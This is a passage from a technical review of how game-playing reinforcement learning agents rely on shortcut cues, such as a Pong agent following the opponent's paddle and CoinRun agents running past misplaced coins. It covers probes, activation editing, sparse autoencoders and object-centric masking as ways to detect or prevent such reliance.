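In Freeway, most of the agents could hardly cross the road when nothing on it was moving. MDQN, for example, fell from 34 crossings to fewer than one. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, and its average score across the altered games was still above an expert human's, but it lost over half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of those 15 games.

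The agents didn't fail after every change. In the shooting game Star Gunner, stopping the flying enemies raised DQN's score from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000.

It is unclear why IMPALA depended so much less on the Pong opponent. Blüml and colleagues suggest that network design matters more than the training algorithm. According to their main text, every pixel-based agent except IMPALA used the standard Atari network, but according to their appendix, the PPO agents had an IMPALA-style convolutional network. If the appendix is right, the convolutional network can't explain the difference between PPO and IMPALA.

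### How people coped with the same changes

Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128 (the main text also gives this number as 134). Each person was assigned one of 15 games, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in the altered version of 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

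People's scores rose substantially in some games. In Kangaroo, the 95% confidence interval was 200 to 791 points before the change and 1,616 to 3,414 after it. But in Pong the intervals overlap (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6), and people lost heavily in both versions. They scored about as badly as the PPO agents did against the still opponent, but unlike with the agents, the change did not make them worse.

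The human players all played the original game first, so some of their gain may come from practice. They may also have known what to expect, since an example of the instructions for Freeway describes the change in advance ("All cars are stopped"), whereas the agents had no warning. Neither is likely to explain a fivefold gain in Kangaroo, but small gains in other games are weak evidence that people adapted.

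### Capable agents that go to the wrong place

An agent can score low because it plays incompetently or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a failure of capability and the second goal misgeneralization.

Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The program generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot memorise one. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

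An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin probably had a small influence on them. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere.

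To find out whether the agents were heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. Yet the value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and fell after the agent passed it. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the coin's presence made no significant difference to the value estimate. The wall therefore raised the predicted reward but didn't make the agent stop, so a saliency map of the value estimate would be a poor guide to where the agent was going.

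In three other experiments, Langosco and colleagues separated cues that had gone together in training:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.
- A mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials that leave out cases where the red line blocked the way.
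- An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

Whether a cue is "wrong" depends on what the designer intended. In the yellow line example, training did not determine whether colour or shape defined the goal, so choosing the gem is a fault only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

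These tests work only in levels where the two goals require different behaviour, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels. In its version of the key game, most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing, because collecting every key means taking long detours. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are not, because an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests. The task must also be hard enough to reveal whether the agent is capable. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the line-and-gem test in a maze of only 5 by 5 squares, where even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects in time.

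Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether behaviour is directed at some goal. For a path τ, they compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the policy pursues a goal, averaged over many possible goals
- p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if the policy has no goal, averaged over many possible policies

Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but the agent's behaviour is, on average, more probable with a goal, p_agt(τ), than without one. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one, which makes it about eight million times more probable with a goal. For a policy that got stuck, the values were 72 with a goal and 69 without one, so its path was more probable without a goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun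 the evidence is that the agents are visibly competent.

### Reliance or an unfamiliar picture?

The main objection to these experiments is that an altered game may produce out-of-distribution inputs, for which a network's output can be arbitrary. Training a Pong agent only on frames with two paddles doesn't ensure that it will respond sensibly to a frame with one. The agent might normally follow the ball and still fail when the opponent disappears, because the missing paddle disrupts the features it uses to locate the ball. Removing the paddle would then change the agent's behavior even though the agent doesn't use the paddle's position to decide where to move, which is the kind of reliance the experiment is meant to detect.

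Making the opponent stand still partly avoids this objection, because both paddles and the ball look normal and each is in a position that also occurs in ordinary play. Only the combination of positions is unusual. Wide gaps between the ball and the opponent's paddle also occur in training whenever the agent wins a point, although the ball is then travelling away from the agent. The agent's failure against a still opponent is therefore better evidence of the shortcut than its failure against an invisible one.

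A control edit, like the one Beylier and colleagues used in Breakout, also helps. For the invisible opponent in Pong, the control could be to erase a roughly paddle-sized part of the score display. If the agent kept winning, the loss of a patch that size would not be enough to explain why it fails when the opponent is invisible.

The results with people help address the worry that the altered game is harder, but they do not show that its frames are familiar to the network, and people bring a lifetime of other experience to a new game. Training agents on the altered version also tests its difficulty. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents against the still opponent from the start. These agents averaged 18.1 points, compared with −12.6 for agents trained on ordinary Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, agents trained on that maze scored 2,228, compared with 456 for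 agents trained on the original. These versions are therefore playable from pixels, and the original agents failed because of what they had learned.

Some of the other versions fail this check. PPO agents trained on Kangaroo without enemies scored zero, as did those trained on Donkey Kong without barrels. In ordinary Kangaroo, agents tend to earn their points by punching monkeys and never learn to climb to the baby kangaroo at the top of the level. Scoring zero without the monkeys shows that they had learned only one way to score, but it is little evidence of whether they attend to the right objects.

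An unfamiliar situation doesn't always cause failure either. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 angles, and their agent coped with most of them, though it may never have seen many of them in training. IMPALA's small loss against the still Pong opponent also shows that frames with a motionless opponent don't confuse every network.

The agent's mistakes are more informative than its score. A confused agent should miss the ball in no particular pattern, but an agent that follows the opponent should move to the opponent's height. The CoinRun agents made the predicted mistake by running to the end of the level while still avoiding obstacles. For Pong, a researcher could record the agent's paddle during games against the still opponent and check whether it stops at the opponent's height, which the score of −12.6 can't show.

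A large drop in score after an object moves doesn't always mean the agent was using a shortcut. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, and moving them one pixel cut it to 1,314. The shields are relevant to the task and still look normal after the move, and people often don't notice so small a shift. It is hard to think of an irrelevant object that the agent could have been following, so it more likely had learned responses to very exact images.

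### When either of two objects will do

Whole-game tests, like saliency maps that score one feature at a time, can also miss cues that substitute for each other. In the simplified Pong invented earlier, an agent that can't track the ball stays put and returns about 100 balls in 1,000. In this example, a tester can hide the ball, the opponent's paddle or both while the game runs as usual. The table adds two invented policies. The either-cue agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, whichever it can see. The both-cue agent moves only when it can see both.

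| Balls returned out of 1,000 | Both visible | Ball hidden | Opponent hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-follower | 960 | 100 | 960 | 100 |
| Paddle-follower | 960 | 960 | 100 | 100 |
| Either-cue agent | 960 | 960 | 960 | 100 |
| Both-cue agent | 960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A tester who hid only one object at a time would conclude that the either-cue agent needs neither object. Hiding both shows that it needs at least one of them. With the both-cue agent, hiding either object removes the agent's entire ability, so each object seems to account for all of it.

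The four conditions together show how an agent combines the two cues. The calculation is the loss from hiding both objects minus the two losses from hiding each one alone. For the ball-follower, this is 860 − 860 − 0 = 0, and the paddle-follower also gets 0. The either-cue agent gets 860 − 0 − 0 = 860, and the both-cue agent gets 860 − 860 − 860 = −860. A positive result means the cues can replace each other, and a negative one means the agent needs them together. Real agents will usually fall between these extremes.

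Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since ten objects can be hidden in 1,024 ways. A practical approach is to measure which objects move together in ordinary play and test those jointly. In Pong, the obvious pair is the ball and the opponent's paddle, which are almost perfectly correlated.

Hiding objects also can't show which cue an agent follows when the cues disagree. Suppose one either-cue agent uses the ball whenever it is visible, and another uses the opponent's paddle whenever that is visible. Both return 960 balls when the opponent's paddle is hidden. If the paddle is instead visible but stuck at one height, the first agent still returns 960, but the second follows the paddle and returns about 100.

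The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested failed when only the opponent was hidden, so they could not play by following the ball alone. They might have been following only the opponent's paddle, or they might have needed both objects. Hiding only the ball would show which, because an agent that follows only the opponent's paddle would still return the ball.

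## Can the network's internal activity show which objects it tracks?

Changing the screen shows whether an agent's play depends on an object, but not how the network turns the image into an action. A Pong agent that fails when its opponent disappears might have no information about the ball, or it might have the ball's exact position and not use it. To find out which, researchers examine the network's activity, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes.

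### Reading positions with a probe

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some fact about the game from the network's activity, while the network stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the ball's height as **w**·**h** + b, where **h** is the list of activations in one layer, and training on labelled frames sets the weights **w** and the constant b. If the estimate is accurate on new frames, the layer contains the ball's height in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

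The probes require the true heights as labels. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took these from the console's memory, using annotated program code to work out which byte holds which quantity. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games, including the positions of balls and enemies, the score and the number of lives. Each of their probes classifies frames by which of 256 possible values a byte holds. They scored the probes with F1, where 1 is perfect.

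They mainly wanted to compare ways of training networks without rewards, but they also probed agents trained with PPO. The table compares these agents with untrained networks of the same kind and with ones trained directly on the labels.

| Network | Mean of 22 games | Pong | Breakout | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
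| PPO agent | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Training the agents to play made most of the variables harder to read, even in Pong, where the agent averaged the maximum score of 21. An untrained network scrambles the image but keeps much of its information, whereas training for reward does nothing to preserve information that doesn't help the network choose an action. The invented ball-follower, for example, needs only the difference between the ball's height and its paddle's height. If the network stores only that difference, 20, no probe can recover the ball's height of 120 from it. These probes also treat an estimate of 119 as being as wrong as an estimate of 20. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that an agent ignores an object. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

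Zhang probed the Breakout and Pong simulators and scored the probes with a more forgiving measure, R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. For the network that represents frames as 16 tokens, the best linear probes in Breakout scored 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position, 0.58 for its height and over 0.99 for the paddle. But a control probe trained on the raw pixels also scored over 0.99 for the paddle, so that result is weak evidence of what the network learned. The raw-pixel probe scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position, which means the network had made that information much easier to extract.

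### Information that is present but unused

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) notes that probing can reveal that information is present in a model but can't determine whether the model uses it. For example, if one unit in a network holds the ball's height but every later layer gives that unit a weight of zero, a probe will read the height perfectly even though the unit has no effect on the agent's actions.

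The probe may also be reading the position of an object other than the ball. The invented paddle-follower's network could contain one unit equal to the opponent's height and no information about the ball. With the ball at 120 and the opponent at 119, a probe that adds one to this unit gives the right height for the ball. If a tester moves the ball to 80 and leaves the opponent in place, the probe still gives 120. Real Pong has the same problem because the two heights are almost perfectly correlated. A researcher who trains and tests a probe only on ordinary play can't tell whether the network tracks the ball or the opponent's paddle.

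### Editing the activity

To test use directly, a researcher changes the activity in one layer, lets the rest of the network run as usual and checks whether the output changes. One way is to copy in activity recorded from another frame, which is called activation patching. Another is to push the activity along the direction a probe has found:

**h**′ = **h** + α**ŵ**

Here **ŵ** is the probe's list of weights scaled to length one, and α sets the size of the push.

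Zhang did this in the Breakout simulator and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weak evidence of use, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably disturb a network more. Zhang reports no control for this, but *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) includes one, an equally long push in a random direction.

At α = 40, pushing along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushing along the ball's. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But the paddle may have moved further than the ball, because a push changes a probe's estimate by α times the length of **w**, which differs from probe to probe. The network is also a simulator, so these edits changed predicted frames and not an agent's actions.

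### Blinding an agent to one hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, analyzed and edited an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. The agent receives a single 64 by 64 pixel image and has no memory. They measured how much each channel in the third of its five convolutional layers contributed to the value estimate. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and looked at the image patches that activated each group most. Several groups matched objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

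These features helped explain some of the agent's errors. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network responded to it as if it were a coin, and the estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

To check that the buzzsaw feature affected play, the researchers removed it. If **v** is the direction of the feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that the layer responded to

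**h** − **v**(**v**·**h**)/‖**v**‖²

which is the original activity without the part that lies along **v**. They did the same in a separate copy for left-moving enemies and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents failed because of each hazard.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
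| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other skills intact. Pushing activity in a random direction would be unlikely to cause such a specific failure. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

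Making buzzsaws invisible on the screen (last row) raised failures by 31.8 percentage points, but removing the feature from the network's activity raised them by only 12.4, or 39% as much. By repeating the activity edit, the researchers could raise that share to only about 50% without harming the agent in other ways, so the network must have other means of detecting buzzsaws.

They did not remove the coin feature. They had selected features by their effect on the value estimate, but a feature can raise that estimate without affecting what the agent does. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues later tested ran past coins that were not in their usual place.

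### Do readable features need varied levels?

In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, Hilton and colleagues could find readable features only in agents trained on many levels. They propose that readable features tend to appear if and only if training is varied enough, and call this the diversity hypothesis. An agent that has memorised a few levels can play them without a general way to detect obstacles such as buzzsaws.

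They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table shows the average of the four judgements.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

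The trend is large, but the judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The two could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, Atari agents should be hard to read, because most Atari games present nearly the same course every time. The low probe scores for PPO agents fit the hypothesis, although Anand and colleagues did not vary the games to test it.

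### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, which had trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location.

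They then replaced the activity of those 11 channels with activity from other mazes and looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent's most likely move there changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The location of the cheese therefore mattered, but the channels also carried something else that affected the agent.

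A stricter test gave a weaker result. Replacing the activity in the 11 channels with activity from random mazes changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% over every open square of 30 mazes. Using activity from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%, so most of the change didn't depend on the cheese's location. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Averaging over every square probably dilutes the effect, since in many corridors the best move is the same wherever the cheese is.

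In one edit, the researchers set one of 32,768 activations, located in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure reliability, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-move probabilities, not rates of reaching the target. On a ten-step path, a value of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of making all ten moves without deviating, although an agent that deviates can still arrive.

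The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Like the CoinRun agent, this network evidently had other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity while the agent moved. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more.

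Unlike hiding the cheese on the screen, editing the network's activity shows where in the network the cheese's position affects the decision, and it leaves the game unchanged. In Pong, the opponent therefore would not react to the edit. But an edit can create activity that no frame would produce, so the agent's behavior may change because the activity is unfamiliar, as it may with an unfamiliar picture.

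When editing a network's internal activity has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because the network may not use the information the researcher meant to change, or the researcher may have edited the wrong numbers. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tested 11 editing methods on DreamerV3, an agent with a learned simulator, in the survival game Crafter. For all 11, the 95% confidence interval for the effect at the eighth step included zero.

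### From objects to plans in Sokoban

The most detailed recent work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activity did far better than probes trained on the raw input, so the probes were not solving the puzzle themselves. Using the probes' learned vectors to edit the activity changed the agent's route.

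In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes were largely unnecessary in a similar agent that plays from pixels. They inspected all 96 channels in its memory and found that 59 marked where boxes or the agent would move. Another 8 mainly marked the locations of targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 had no pattern they could recognise. They also traced the weights to show how objects lead to moves. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start short path segments beside them, other filters extend the segments square by square, and signals from targets and obstacles stop the extension.

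The researchers tested these labels by trying to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe directions. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%, so the probe for that movement was a poor guide to what to edit. However, the researchers note that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

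Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The agent may still depend on the object channels, because the test erased only their memory and the network could immediately recompute the positions of boxes and targets from the screen. Four other networks trained from different random starts had similar path channels.

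### Who decides what a feature means?

In all of these studies, people chose or named the objects. Labels from a game's memory are accurate, but they cover only the variables someone looked up. Hilton and colleagues wrote their labels by hand, and some were ambiguous, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Their coin feature also responded to a white square in the corner of the image, which indicated that the agent was running right at full speed.

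A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find features without being given a list of objects. It rewrites a layer's activity as a new, usually longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Researchers hope each number will stand for one recognisable thing. So far, the results for game-playing agents are modest. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), every readable feature this method found was already visible in a single channel, and its features for the agent's actions scored 5.9% lower on F1 than the channels did. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, found some readable features in a DQN agent, but also many that never became active.

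Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, report better matches. Their agent receives a description of a board in symbols, not pixels, and sorts objects into four buckets by a hidden rule about shape. For each shape and bucket, they selected the features that coincided with it at least 80% of the time when active. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of those involving a given bucket. But when at least one feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. They had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which partly explains why some features match its choice of bucket. They did not edit the features to see whether the agent's moves changed.

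*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) selects features that coincide with key moments in a robot's motion, instead of naming features one by one. It then edits the selected features while the robot performs the task. The researcher still has to decide which moments count, and could miss a cue that matters at other times. Similarly, a probe trained to find the ball in Pong won't reveal that the agent follows the opponent's paddle unless someone also tests for the paddle.

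## Does removing the background from the input make agents rely on the right objects?

Probes and activity edits examine an agent after training, but researchers can also limit what an agent can rely on by deleting parts of the image before the network receives it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml and colleagues do this with a method called Object-Centric Attention via Masking (OCCAM). *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses the same acronym for a different method, which masks images before classifying them.

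### How OCCAM masks a frame

An object extractor finds the objects in each frame and draws a bounding box (a rectangle) around each one. OCCAM blanks everything outside the boxes, and a standard convolutional network trains on the result. In the experiments, the boxes came from OCAtari, which reads the objects' positions from the game's memory and so makes few mistakes.

Blüml and colleagues tried four kinds of mask:

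| Mask | What the network receives | What is lost besides the background |
|---|---|---|
| Object mask | The original pixels inside each box | Nothing |
| Binary mask | A white rectangle for each object | Brightness, shape and type |
| Class mask | A rectangle in one shade for each type of object | Brightness and shape |
| Planes | A separate black-and-white image for each type | Brightness and shape |

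In a binary mask of Pong, the ball and both paddles are white rectangles, so the network can distinguish them only by size, position and movement. Giving each object type its own plane keeps the types apart but enlarges the input. With three types, a stack of four frames becomes twelve images. The idea of planes comes partly from Davidson and Lake, who substantially raised a strong Atari agent's score in Frostbite by giving it hand-designed object representations (*Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

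Masking guarantees that the agent can't rely on the deleted pixels, but the agent may still rely on any of the objects that remain. This guarantee needs no experiment because it follows from how the policy is defined. If m(s) is the masked version of the input *s*, the policy is π(a|m(s)), so a screen edit that leaves m(s) the same can't change the action probabilities.

### Scores in ordinary and recoloured games

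Blüml and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 12 Atari games, using each type of mask, ordinary grey frames, or a list of object properties such as position and size as input. For each game and input type, they trained three agents for 40 million frames, then tested each agent on ten games without further training.

Removing the background did little harm in the original games. All the masked agents beat the ordinary agent in Ms. Pac-Man (4,549 to 7,188 points against 3,174) and Space Invaders (802 to 988 against 543). They did slightly worse in Amidar, and the object masks also lowered the score in Bank Heist, from 1,177 to 876. The agent given a property list instead of an image did poorly in some games, scoring 49 in Breakout against the ordinary agent's 290.

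The next table gives scores before and after changes to the objects' appearance.

| Change | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 |
| Freeway: black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 32 → 33 | 33 → 33 |
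| Riverraid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 |

Agents given binary masks still perform well when objects are recoloured because the masks contain no colour. A recoloured object is still a white rectangle, so the network receives the same kind of input as before. This is useful for building a robust agent, but it is little evidence that the agent has learned which objects matter, because an agent that followed the wrong rectangle would pass the same test.

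Object masks keep the pixels inside the boxes, so they protect the agent less. In Freeway, they may even hide the cars, since a black car is hard to see on a blanked background. The planes failed in Amidar, perhaps because the extractor classifies pigs separately from the usual warriors. The enemies would then disappear from the plane where the agent had learned to expect them.

### Pong with the opponent stopped or hidden

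The opponent's paddle is an object, so all four masks keep it, and a masked agent could still learn to follow it. To test for this, Blüml and colleagues used the two changes that had exposed the shortcut in pixel-based agents. They also repeated the still-opponent test with a common form of noise, a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one.

| Version of Pong | Ordinary frames | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Property list |
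|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Opponent stands still | −4 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 12 | −21 |
| Opponent hidden | – | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Original, with noise | 17 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Opponent stands still, with noise | −7 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 17 | −19 |

The masked agents depended less on the opponent. They won every point when it was hidden, presumably by following the ball. But the score of the agents with class masks fell from 21 to 8 when the opponent was visible and standing still. This pattern would occur if the agents could play using the ball alone but still gave some weight to the opponent's paddle whenever it was visible.

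The size of the improvement is uncertain. Without noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 20 for binary masks and from −1 to 20 for planes, and each average comes from only three trained agents. A shorter paper by most of the same researchers, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues' *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reports smaller gains. Its averages against the still opponent are 8.6 for object masks and 7.2 for binary masks (standard deviation 10.9), compared with −10.2 for ordinary frames.

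### Why did masking help in Pong?

Blüml and colleagues start from the idea that networks tend to rely on whichever useful feature is easiest to extract. They argue that masking makes the objects easier to extract, and that a convolutional network favours relationships between nearby objects. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent's paddle is on the other side of the screen, so it should be easier for the network to position its paddle from the ball's position than from the opponent's paddle. The result for the property list fits this account, because a list has no spatial layout that places objects near each other.

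However, the agents trained on ordinary frames also used a convolutional network, so a preference for nearby objects can't by itself explain why they scored −4 and the object-mask agents scored 20. The mask must also matter, but it is unclear how. Pong's background is almost plain, so it has little to distract an agent. The amount of information deleted doesn't explain the differences between masks either, because object masks, which delete the least, did best without noise, but planes did best with noise.

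Contrast is another possible explanation, since a small ball may be easier to detect on a black background than on the game's usual one. Training the same network on ordinary frames with only the background colour changed to black would show whether contrast alone could explain the result.

Some agents may also avoid the shortcut without a mask. C51, a descendant of DQN, scored 18 against the still opponent using ordinary frames. But it scored only 1 with noise, and C51 agents in the later study by Blüml and colleagues scored −13, so it is hard to say how much C51 relies on the opponent. A high score against the still opponent in one set of games is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

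The benefit in Pong did not extend to most other changes in the rules. In Freeway with all the cars stopped, the masked agents crossed the road between 0 and 8 times, about as poorly as the ordinary agent, which crossed 7 times. With class masks, moving the shields three pixels in Space Invaders cut the score from 802 to 318. The later study by Blüml and colleagues, which compared object-based agents on 15 altered games, also found that the agents coped well with new colours but lost much of their score after most changes to the rules. Its SCoBots were an exception in Freeway, where stopping the cars raised their score from 30 crossings to 41.

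### When the mask removes something relevant

The Riverraid agents that memorised their course were OCCAM agents. OCAtari does not list the river as an object, so every OCCAM mask removes it. The OCCAM agents therefore lost far more points than the ordinary agent when Blüml and colleagues replaced the winding river with a single straight channel of constant width.

The masked agents failed on the straight river because they could not see that the banks had moved. The course itself is no harder. A DQN agent that could see the river improved from 8,987 points to 13,066, and with noise the ordinary PPO agent also improved slightly, from 7,888 to 8,104.

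As masking guarantees, none of the masked agents relied on the river's pixels. But they still needed to know where the banks were, and they had to rely on their memory of one river course, which was a worse guide than the pixels. The high scores in the original game did not reveal this problem, and Blüml and colleagues first present them as a sign that the remaining features are enough for learning.

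The masks also delete the walls in Ms. Pac-Man, but the comparison is less clear there because every agent failed in a new maze. The masked agents scored between 264 and 435, and the ordinary agent, which could see the walls, scored 168. An agent that has seen only one maze has little reason to learn how walls work, whether or not they are visible.

Masking may also hurt agents even when it removes nothing that seems relevant. In their shorter paper, Blüml and colleagues swapped the two players' positions in Boxing. Agents with object masks averaged −6 points, compared with 57 for ordinary frames and 41 for binary masks. The standard deviations were between 40 and 58 points, so the difference could partly be chance. If the difference is real, the object-mask agents had learned to fight from one side of the ring, which masking doesn't prevent.

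### Deleting the opponent by hand

Deleting the opponent's paddle too is a more direct way to stop an agent from following it. Delfosse and colleagues did this with SCoBots, the agents whose readable decisions led them to discover the Pong shortcut. A SCoBot has a list of the objects in the last two frames, with properties such as type, position, size and colour. Its network, and later the decision tree that replaces the network, uses this list and the relations calculated from it.

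Because every number has a known meaning, a person can remove any of them before training, which Delfosse and colleagues call concept pruning. Pruning can remove an object, a property, a formula, or the use of a formula on a particular pair of objects.

The choice of what to remove matters because a network may be able to compute a removed value from those that remain. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100, the ball is at 120 and the opponent's paddle is at 119. The relations include a distance of 20 to the ball and 19 to the opponent's paddle. If someone removes only the second distance but leaves both paddles' heights, a network can recover it by subtracting 100 from 119. Delfosse and colleagues found that networks recover this kind of information easily. When the researchers removed all the relations, the versions that kept a neural network got noticeably worse in only one of nine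 games, while the decision trees got worse in six.

In Pong, the researchers therefore removed the opponent from the agents' input. These pruned agents learned to win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. They averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots whose input included the opponent and 16.4 for pixel-based agents. When the researchers hid the opponent on the screen, the unpruned SCoBots played no better than at random. The pruned ones could still play, which follows from their design, since their input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible.

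In Pong, pruning the opponent from the input guarantees that the agent can't rely on it, which masking the background doesn't. But the researcher has to know what to prune. Delfosse and colleagues knew only because they had read a decision tree and then tested what it suggested. With that knowledge, a researcher could also delete the opponent's box from an OCCAM mask, or leave out the opponent's plane.

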